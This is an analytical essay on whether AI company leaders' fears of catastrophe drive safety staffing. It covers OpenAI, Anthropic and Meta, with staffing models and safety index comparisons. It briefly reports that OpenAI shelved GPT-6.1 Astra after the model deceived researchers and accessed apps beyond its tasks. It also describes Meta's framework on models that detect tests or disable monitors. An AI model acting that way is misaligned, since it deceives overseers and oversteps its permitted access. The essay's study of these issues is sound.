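OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help, but in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

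The decision left OpenAI without a product that was almost ready, but not for long. OpenAI published the safety report on the successor, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. If the successor went on sale the same day, customers got their improved model about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October the release would have been. They had other new models in the meantime, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September. OpenAI was also short of chips, and that month it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that can't serve more customers loses less by postponing a product that would attract them.

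An insincere leader might well have made the same decision. Businesses don't want an assistant that lies to them and opens applications without permission, so OpenAI could have shelved the model on product safety grounds alone. The decision would be stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe if customers had loved the model and only the safety researchers had objected.

The way the news came out is slightly better evidence of sincerity. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it, and if a leak forced OpenAI to speak, the company may not have made the decision with an audience in mind. But Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the news broke the day before AI executives met President Trump. Companies also sometimes leak things that make them look good.

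OpenAI also had to consider its own staff. After the company slowed down in August, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, keeping valuable researchers makes up for some of what OpenAI loses by slowing down, so the slowdown is weaker evidence of Altman's own beliefs. Altman could slow down because his researchers care about the danger, even if he doesn't.

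### From signals to commitments

A company can do all these things once and never again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He was asking for a credible commitment, which makes it harder for a leader to change course later. Such a commitment protects outsiders even if they have misjudged the leader or someone else takes over, whereas a signal is only evidence of what the leader wants now.

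AI companies have made few commitments of this kind. After Anthropic weakened its safety policy early in 2026, the AI Safety Newsletter concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked robust commitments against releasing AI that they themselves judged highly dangerous. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, campaigns on the issue, but Amodei also describes Anthropic's latest steps as voluntary and only hopes to formalise them. One is an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to help build better ones. He suggests that the law require a wait of at least 60 to 90 days.

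According to Lifland, if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, this would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. But the company would have to repeat the wait for every new model, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as experimental, so Anthropic could drop it without breaking a promise.

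Companies would find a legal requirement harder to drop than a voluntary commitment. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and argues that this would also give companies a reason to improve their safeguards. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects disputes over which models are too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is immature. An inspector could at least measure how much computing power a company uses.

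Companies could make similar commitments about safety staff and computing power. Suppose a company promises its safety researchers a fixed amount of computing power, lets outside evaluators check, and deposits $500 million that it forfeits if it breaks the promise. Whatever its leader privately believed, he would be tempted to divert the chips to a new product only if that were worth more than $500 million. OpenAI's 2023 pledge included neither outside inspection nor a penalty. A promise about headcount would be easier to evade because the company could simply change job titles, so the evaluators would also have to check what work those employees did.

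## Who joins which company, and how staff change leaders' views

Companies with worried leaders can have larger safety teams even if no leader decided to hire more safety staff. Worried researchers can choose to join worried founders (selection), and staff can change what a leader believes, or at least says (reverse causation).

### The people who left OpenAI

Anthropic is the main case of selection. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Accounts of their reasons differ slightly. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, writes that they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, says they worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards, and ABC15 cites concerns about governance. Someone could have any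 of these complaints without expecting human extinction, but Amodei had been working on AI's risks since 2016.

A split like this changes the staffing of two companies without changing anyone's views. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 researchers, including 20 who worked on safety, and 10 of those 20 left to start a company. OpenAI's safety share would fall from 20% to 11% and the new company's would be 100%, but the industry would still have 20 safety researchers. An outsider would correctly observe that the company with the more worried founders had the larger safety share, although neither company had hired anyone new.

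Jan Leike made the same move in May 2024, after resigning as co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team. He said he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission", and Lazzaro thought the new job sounded almost identical to the old one. It included scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves. His move left the two companies' combined safety headcount unchanged, with one person fewer at OpenAI and one more at Anthropic. The field may still have gained, because Leike had been short of chips at OpenAI and could presumably do more with a better supply.

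Some moves fit this pattern less well. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on alignment, joined Anthropic in August 2024 but left for a start-up in February 2025. OpenAI later hired its head of Preparedness from Anthropic, so safety specialists sometimes move in the opposite direction.

### Moves between the companies

A few well-known people may not be typical, but Nolan reports broader data from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

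The companies rank in the same order by these retention rates as by their leaders' concern about catastrophe, if Hassabis counts as DeepMind's leader and Zuckerberg as Meta's. But four companies would match a given order by chance one time in 24, and people stay in jobs for many reasons. DeepMind, for example, reportedly makes some researchers wait six to 12 months on full pay before they can join a rival, which would discourage them from leaving, whatever they thought of its safety work.

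The ratios are also weak evidence about safety researchers, because the data cover engineers in general. Nolan mentions several other attractions of Anthropic, including researchers' autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of its Claude models with developers. The companies' sizes also matter if the ratios compare numbers of moves. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers, Anthropic has 500, and each engineer has a 2% chance of moving to the other company. On average, 40 would move to Anthropic and 10 to OpenAI, a ratio of four to one, even though nobody prefers either company.

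A better test would compare safety researchers with other engineers. If safety researchers moved to Anthropic at a ratio of 20 to 1 and other engineers at 6 to 1, Anthropic's products or working hours would not easily explain the difference.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months there, had also worked at OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked in a race (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This difference would arise if people who worry more about AI risk tended to join Anthropic, but people may also become more worried after they join because their new colleagues are.

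### Whom the staff give money to

Political donations are another way to check whether staff share their leaders' views. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff donated in line with their executives, while the OpenAI employees who gave the most opposed their president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had each given $12.5 million to Leading the Future, together half of the $50 million they had pledged (Fearn, 2026). Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for AI companies.

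Transformer lists 39 donations by OpenAI employees in federal races. Of these, 19 went to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, and 18 to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who defended states' right to pass AI safety laws. These 37 donations totaled $103,050. Brockman's single donation to Leading the Future was about 121 times as much, and 99% of the listed money went to the side that opposes strict rules.

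The donors are a small and unusual group. Some gave more than once, so there were fewer than 37 of them, under 1% of the roughly 4,000 people OpenAI employed in February. Their disagreement was with Brockman, who isn't the chief executive, and it was about regulation rather than extinction. OpenAI also said that summer, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, that staff and executives donate for themselves and not for the company.

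Even so, these donations are evidence that selection is far from perfect at OpenAI. Some of the donors may have come for the pay or the research. Others may have joined when OpenAI was closer to the nonprofit laboratory its founders described in 2015, and a company can keep such people long after its leaders' politics change. Its staff would then reflect its leaders' past beliefs better than their current ones.

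### Why a simple comparison misleads

Researchers who want to know how belief affects staffing might plot the companies on a graph, draw the line that fits best and treat its slope as the effect. Two equations show what can go wrong:

S = bB + u

B = dS + v

S is a company's safety staffing and B is how strongly its leader believes in catastrophic risk, both measured as differences from the industry average. A one-unit rise in B raises S by b units (direct allocation), and a one-unit rise in S raises B by d units (reverse causation). Everything else that affects staffing, such as lawsuits or a new law, goes into u, and everything else that affects belief, such as the leader's temperament, goes into v. We assume for now that u and v are unrelated.

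Substituting each equation into the other gives S = (bv + u)/(1 − bd) and B = (v + du)/(1 − bd), as long as bd is less than 1. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of S and B (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of B (how widely B varies between companies). The factor 1 − bd cancels, leaving:

slope = (b·var(v) + d·var(u)) / (var(v) + d²·var(u))

where var(u) and var(v) are the variances of u and v.

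Suppose belief has no effect on staffing, so b = 0, while d = 0.5 and both variances are 1. The slope is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. A researcher would conclude that an extra unit of belief adds 0.4 units of staffing, when the true effect is zero. In this example, some companies had more safety staff for other reasons, and those staff alarmed their leaders.

Selection can produce the same slope even when b and d are both zero. Under selection, whatever makes a leader worried also makes the company attractive to worried researchers, so u and v are related. The slope is then the covariance of u and v divided by the variance of v. The table compares several cases with both variances kept at 1, so a covariance of 0.4 gives a slope of 0.4.

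| What happens | b | d | Covariance of u and v | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief raises staffing | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Staff alarm the leader | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Worried people join worried founders | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Belief raises staffing and staff alarm the leader | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Belief raises staffing and staff reassure the leader | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.08 |

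Safety staff could well reassure a leader, who may worry less knowing that capable people are working on the problem. The measured slope can then be slightly negative even though belief increases staffing. Adding companies wouldn't solve these problems, because direct allocation, reverse causation and selection can each produce a slope of 0.4 whether the sample has five companies or a thousand.

### What staff won in 2026

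Top researchers have unusual power over their employers because so few people can do their jobs. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers had pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

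OpenAI's staff appear to have won at least one clear concession. At the end of September Brockman told them he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits the employees, drawing on internal messages. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, refers more generally to an intense backlash. The Brockmans had already given the first $25 million by then, and Brockman's remark about a distraction doesn't show that staff changed his mind about regulation.

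Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed the Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI replied that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to political hostility and the recent safety incidents. All three accounts could be partly true, since the incidents gave staff, voters and executives the same reason to worry at the same time.

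Staff may have influenced Amodei's proposals more than his beliefs. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. This seems to be the petition that Curi calls "pacing the frontier", and two months later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had already been worried for a decade, but the signatories may have given him the slogan and some confidence that his own researchers would accept a slower pace.

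OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Altman backed a slower pace about a week later. Pachocki may have persuaded him, but Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation also became public that week.

These concessions concerned donations, laws and the pace of development, and none of them added anybody to a safety team. They are evidence that staff can influence what leaders say and do, but only indirect evidence about staffing. OpenAI's safety team shrank on 1 October, when the company dismissed three employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes them as safety researchers. Three people would be a fifth of the 15 technical safety staff in the September 2025 estimate, though it isn't known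 whether that estimate included them. If their colleagues think the dismissals were partly about dissent, they may argue less openly.

Staff don't always use their power to push for caution. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees used it to get Altman reinstated, although Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, had voted to dismiss him.

### Coxon and Robinson resign

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so his resignation from Anthropic didn't change the size of any company's safety team. But leaving cost him money, which suggests his concerns were sincere. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so it is hard to see how he expected to profit. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic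 compromise on safety, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

Two of his colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

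If Marks is right, selection could be the reason, because the people who joined Anthropic earliest may have been the most worried and are now senior. Senior people may also have become worried on the job, because they see alarming test results before others do. Or the company may promote people who share its founders' fears.

Hubinger, at least, was worried about catastrophic AI risk before he joined Anthropic. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that Hubinger, his former manager, had been working on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. Anthropic is only about five years old, so he began that work before the company existed.

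Joe Benton reduced Anthropic's safety headcount when he left its safety team in late August to join METR. He left because he thinks competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety and that outsiders need to be able to check what the companies do. A safety team can therefore shrink because its members have become more worried, whereas one would expect a chart of belief against staffing to show larger teams where worry is greater.

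David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted the kind of rigour people expect at a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

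Robinson's essay is a reason for caution about how much staff had changed OpenAI. He still thought the culture was broken three weeks after Altman had endorsed a slower pace and just days after the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Either the leaders' new statements hadn't yet influenced the people who prepare launches, or they had and he considered the change too small.

OpenAI had already lost several other people who might have argued with Altman. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Resignations like these might alarm a chief executive, but they also leave him with fewer senior colleagues who will tell him what he doesn't want to hear. Earlier departures from xAI may have had the same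 effect on Musk.

### Should safety researchers leave?

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning (the method behind today's AI), asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to resign. In his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the idea that each company has to win because it alone would use the technology morally, since he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

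Bengio gives a rare first-hand account of how AI researchers talk themselves into staying. He says he spent years "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could carry on with work he loved, and he only changed course after ChatGPT came out. But he also has an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to recruit the people he is addressing. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

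He concedes that researchers inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. They can test models nobody else has seen. They may also be able to change company policy, as OpenAI's staff say they did. Hubinger's statement attracted attention partly because he still worked at Anthropic. Benton adds that many of his friends in the companies fear that less conscientious people would take their places if they left.

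The effect of a safety researcher leaving a company depends largely on who replaces her. Suppose she does 10 units of useful work a year inside the company and would do 6 outside, where chips are scarce. If the company replaces her with someone new to the field who does 7, the total rises from 10 to 13. If it leaves the post empty, the total falls to 6. If it hires someone from a nonprofit who also does 7, but who was doing 5 units there that nobody else takes over, the total falls from 15 to 13. There are so few experienced safety researchers that companies may well have to hire from nonprofits or from each other.

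Bengio would probably say this calculation overvalues inside work. If a researcher mainly makes a dangerous model easier to sell, her 10 units could actually be a net harm, and she should leave even if the outside job is worse. Someone who thinks companies will build the model anyway will give more weight to the protections she adds. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether safety staff slow the race, speed it up or have no effect on its pace, which nobody has measured.

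A threat to resign works only if people sometimes carry it out, but anyone who resigns loses a chance to argue with management. If many worried researchers followed Bengio's advice and left, safety teams would shrink most at the companies whose staff were most afraid. Leaders there would hear fewer warnings, and it would be even harder to infer their beliefs from a small safety team.

### Which came first?

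The best way to separate selection from reverse causation is to find out what people believed before they were hired, as Chin's team did for chief executives. Many AI researchers have left dated records of their views. Someone who signed the extinction statement in 2023 as an academic and joined Anthropic in 2025 was already worried when she arrived. Someone who first expressed concern in the July 2026 letter, after three years at OpenAI, may have become worried there, though he could also have been worried earlier without saying so. A study could compare the 2023 signatories with similar researchers who didn't sign, and see whether the signatories were later more likely to join companies with worried leaders, especially for lower pay.

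To test whether staff change leaders' beliefs, researchers would need a change in staffing that the leaders didn't choose. A law might provide one if it required companies above a certain size to employ more safety researchers. If leaders of companies just above the threshold became more worried than leaders of companies just below it, particularly if they cited their own teams' findings, that would be good evidence that d is above zero. There are probably too few large AI companies for this to work well today.

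It would also help to distinguish persuasion from pressure. A leader whom staff have persuaded should say the same things in private messages as in public, and keep saying them after those staff leave. If he was only giving in to a threat, he will probably drop the subject once they are gone or easier to replace. Brockman's change of plan looks more like giving in, while it is too early to say which applies to Altman.

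Evidence for selection is compatible with leaders' beliefs having an effect, because founders' beliefs often attract the worried researchers. In the equations, a founder's early fear can increase both v, his later worry, and u, the supply of people who want to work for him. Then b, the effect of his current belief, could be zero even though the company has a safety team only because of his earlier belief. For example, if Anthropic's founders had been unworried in 2021, they would probably have stayed at OpenAI or built a very different company.

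It is harder to work out how much those founders added to the whole field. Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, according to the September 2025 estimate. If 30 of them would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere, the founders' beliefs added only ten people to the field, though those beliefs explain why all 40 were at Anthropic.

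## What happened when leadership changed

The five companies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of their leaders' beliefs. When one company changes leaders, researchers can instead compare that company before and after the change. Most of its staff, products and owners stay the same from one month to the next, while its leaders' beliefs may change suddenly.

Meta, OpenAI and Google all changed who had power over their AI work between 2023 and 2025. None of these changes was as random as the sudden deaths that economists use to study the effects of chief executives, so each case needs to be checked for other causes.

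### Difference-in-differences

A plain before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because safety teams may be growing everywhere. Suppose a company gets a more worried leader and its safety team grows from 20 people to 35 in a year. If teams at similar companies grew from 20 to 30 over the same year, ten of the 15 new people would probably have arrived anyway. The new leader's effect is the other five. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

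effect = (after − before, at the affected company) − (after − before, at similar companies)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the companies equally, such as a general panic about AI. The formula uses only changes, so it also removes permanent differences between companies.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new leader the affected company would have changed by as much as the others did. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the companies followed similar trends before the change. The estimate will also be wrong if something else happened to the affected company at about the same time, or if the new leader's arrival also affects the comparison companies, for example because staff who dislike the new leader go to work for them.

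### Alexandr Wang arrives at Meta

Meta had shown little work on catastrophic risk before 2025. It scored 0.65 in the first AI Safety Index in December 2024, the lowest of six companies. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* lists failing grades for Meta in safety frameworks, existential safety strategy and transparency. Meta published its first framework for the most advanced models in February 2025, four months before Wang arrived, so his arrival doesn't explain why the company has one.

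Zuckerberg seems to have hired Wang because Meta was falling behind. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described Meta as struggling to keep up with rivals such as China's DeepSeek and losing top AI staff, including a software engineer who later created Claude Code at Anthropic. At the end of that month, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI projects under the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Fortune called the move a bet on unlimited capital, top talent and computing power. In August, Wang split the organisation into four teams to speed up its work. Safety was not one of its core areas, which were research, product and infrastructure, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*.

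These commercial motives make the case more useful. If Zuckerberg had hired Wang to expand safety work, any later expansion would only reflect Zuckerberg's own goal. Because he apparently wanted better models, an increase is more likely to come from Wang's views, or from something else that changed at the same time.

Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, announced in November that he would leave at the end of the year. Meta's visible safety work increased the following spring. It's unclear whether his departure contributed, because he hadn't run a budget for years and the increase also coincided with the April 2026 release of Muse Spark, Meta's first major model under Wang.

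On the day of that launch, Meta published the second version of its safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and, for the first time, loss of control. The framework looks for two kinds of failure, in which Meta loses the ability either to test whether a model is safe before releasing it or to monitor the model afterwards. For example, AI research might speed up so much that new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them, or a model might recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. A model might also disable the systems that monitor it.

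Meta has applied the framework to its own models. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) reports that Muse Spark didn't have enough autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. By July, its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached the "high" risk threshold in at least one other area before safeguards were applied. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model (Meta, 2026).

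### How many people work on safety at Meta?

The new framework names a Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the chief AI officer and must carry out the risk assessments. It also commits the chief AI officer to giving the director enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work. This seems like direct allocation, but it includes no figure to check against, whereas OpenAI's critics could compare what its Superalignment team received with the 20% the company had promised.

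Two Meta teams wrote the July report on Muse Spark 1.1. One works on preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment, and the other works on AI security. Meta named the same two teams in the Future of Life Institute's survey but didn't give their sizes.

Nobody outside Meta can calculate a difference-in-differences for its safety headcount, because the only outside estimate, of five technical safety staff, dates from September 2025, three months after Wang arrived. There is no comparable figure for spring 2025 or for 2026. Meta may have hired many safety researchers under Wang, or it may have moved existing staff into teams with new names.

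Meta did hire some people with relevant skills. In June 2026 it recruited the three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, and other members of their team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that the start-up made tools for automated red teaming and for blocking unsafe behaviour while a model runs. In an internal memo about the hires, Meta stressed the safety of products for billions of people and of increasingly capable agents. Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, who had led the products team in the 2025 reorganisation. Much of the recruits' work may therefore be product safety. They were already working on AI security, so hiring them largely moved expertise from Virtue AI to Meta.

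### Meta's score

Without staff numbers, Meta's score in the index is the best available measure of change at the company. The table combines four editions of the index and compares Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Edition | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Average of the other three | Meta's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.65 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 1.02 |
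| Summer 2025 | 1.06 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 2.17 | 1.11 |
| Winter 2025 | 1.10 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 1.32 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 2.32 | 1.00 |

From Winter 2025 to Summer 2026, Meta's score rose by 0.22. Anthropic's fell by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07, an average fall of about 0.04. The difference-in-differences is 0.22 − (−0.04) = 0.26 points, slightly less than the step from a D to a D+.

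But Winter 2025 is a poor baseline, because the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for that edition until 8 November 2025, when Wang had been at Meta for about five months. The Summer 2025 edition came out on 17 July, less than three weeks after Zuckerberg announced the new organisation, so it mostly reflects Meta before the change. Measured from the Summer edition, Meta gained 0.26 and the other three gained an average of 0.15, which leaves an effect of only 0.11. Measured from 2024, the effect is 0.02. Meta was about one point behind the leading companies both before Wang arrived and in 2026.

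The parallel-trends assumption also looks doubtful. Meta fell further behind the other three companies in both editions before its recovery. If it would have kept falling behind without Wang, 0.26 understates what changed under him. If its Winter 2025 score was unusually low, some of the recovery would have happened anyway.

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is even weaker evidence. In Winter 2025 it scored 1.10, behind xAI (1.17) and Z.ai (1.12). By the following summer xAI had dropped to 0.65 and Z.ai to 0.88, so Meta would have come fourth even if its score hadn't changed.

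Still, Meta was the only one of the eight companies in both editions whose score went up. If leadership had no effect and each company was equally likely to improve most, Meta would have had a one-in-eight chance of doing so. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, and Meta no longer stands out when the comparison starts from the earlier baseline. From Summer 2025 to Summer 2026, Meta and Z.ai both gained 0.26, although Z.ai had not hired Wang, and Google DeepMind gained 0.25.

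The individual grades show more clearly what improved. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Domain | Meta, Winter 2025 | Meta, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |

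The biggest improvement was in information sharing. One indicator in that domain is whether a company answers the Institute's survey, which Meta did in 2026 but not in 2025. The answers are useful to outsiders, but writing them takes a few staff a few days and doesn't make any model safer.

Meta still got an F in existential safety, the domain most relevant to whether leaders' fears affect safety work. Reviewers did welcome Meta's starting to engage with the risks of the most advanced AI. An F covers a range of low scores, so Meta may have made some progress that the grade doesn't show.

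The Institute also changed its methods between the two editions. It added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and its review panel lost two members and gained one. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of such changes only if they affected every company equally. The new indicator for incidents may have lowered Meta's score in particular, since reviewers criticised its record on children's safety. Without the new indicators, Meta's improvement might have looked larger.

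### Did new laws do it?

California's governor signed SB 53, the state's AI disclosure law, on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), three months after Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Brookings, it requires developers to review and update their safety frameworks every year and to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing a new model. Meta would have had to do much of this no matter who ran its AI division.

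Parts of Meta's new framework seem closely based on the Californian law. The law, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, protects staff who report that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Meta's framework uses the same phrase for the dangers its staff will be able to report. The law also requires companies to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and Meta promises to send relevant authorities summaries of its assessments of internal use.

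SB 53 may have influenced even the new section on loss of control. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade the control of their developer or user, help with weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Meta's framework covers roughly the same three subjects. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign in 2025, adds harmful manipulation, which is not one of the framework's three areas. California therefore seems to have influenced the framework more than Europe did, although the EU's AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code.

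Difference-in-differences may not remove the effect of SB 53, even though the law also applies to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The law probably required more change from Meta, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published more about their safety practices.

xAI is a better comparison for this purpose, because the law applied to it and its framework started with the same grade as Meta's, a D+. By Summer 2026 Meta's had risen to a C-, while xAI's had fallen to a D. In grade points, Meta gained 0.4 and xAI lost 0.3, a difference-in-differences of 0.7 in this one domain. The law clearly wasn't enough to improve every weak framework. However, xAI had lost several senior safety people in the meantime, so part of the 0.7 may measure its decline instead of Meta's progress.

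Meta also promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave and to test whether they follow it, which SB 53 doesn't appear to require. The specification would include that models should accept being shut down and not seek power by coercion. Wang or his safety staff may have wanted these commitments. But the same framework dropped the old rule that Meta would stop developing a model at the most dangerous level, which would be surprising if the new leadership was simply more frightened.

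### Whose belief changed at Meta?

Zuckerberg controlled Meta before, during and after the reorganisation, so if only his beliefs mattered, there was no change of leader at Meta to study.

Mark Zuckerberg may have become somewhat more cautious. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that, about a month after the reorganisation, he published a manifesto warning that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta had to be careful about what it released as open source. Meta had previously let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, but it kept those of Muse Spark private. This made misuse easier to control and addressed a complaint in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 AI Safety Index.

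Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the weights private. *Life After Llama* notes that the proprietary release positioned Meta to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers, who are less likely to pay for a model they can download. Zuckerberg's new caution could therefore be sincere or a rationalisation of a better business model.

Wang's beliefs fit the changes more closely. He had written about catastrophic risks before he joined Meta. The New Indian Express reports that in November 2026 he urged AI companies to prioritise safety, alignment and security, and wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Under the new framework, he and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide how dangerous a model is and whether Meta can release it, which gives his opinion a formal role that LeCun's never had.

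Perhaps Zuckerberg's views hardly changed but he handed the decisions to someone more worried. If so, an executive's beliefs can affect safety work even when the chief executive doesn't share them. Or perhaps no one's beliefs made much difference, and Meta was responding, as a company would, to having a stronger model, a new law to obey and business customers to reassure. Fortune (2026) reports that Wang's organisation spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI systems from the ground up, so a great deal changed besides the leadership.

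Meta's next few years could help distinguish between these explanations. If Wang left and his successor kept the safety teams at the same size, Wang's beliefs would look less important than the law or the product. If the teams shrank while the law stayed in place, that would suggest his beliefs had mattered, provided the successor was less worried and Meta wasn't cutting jobs everywhere.

### OpenAI's board crisis

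OpenAI's chief executive was out of the job for only a few days during the company's crisis in November 2023, but the group of people who could overrule him changed.

On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members had turned against him: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to groups that worry about catastrophic AI risk. Altman and Greg Brockman held the other two seats.

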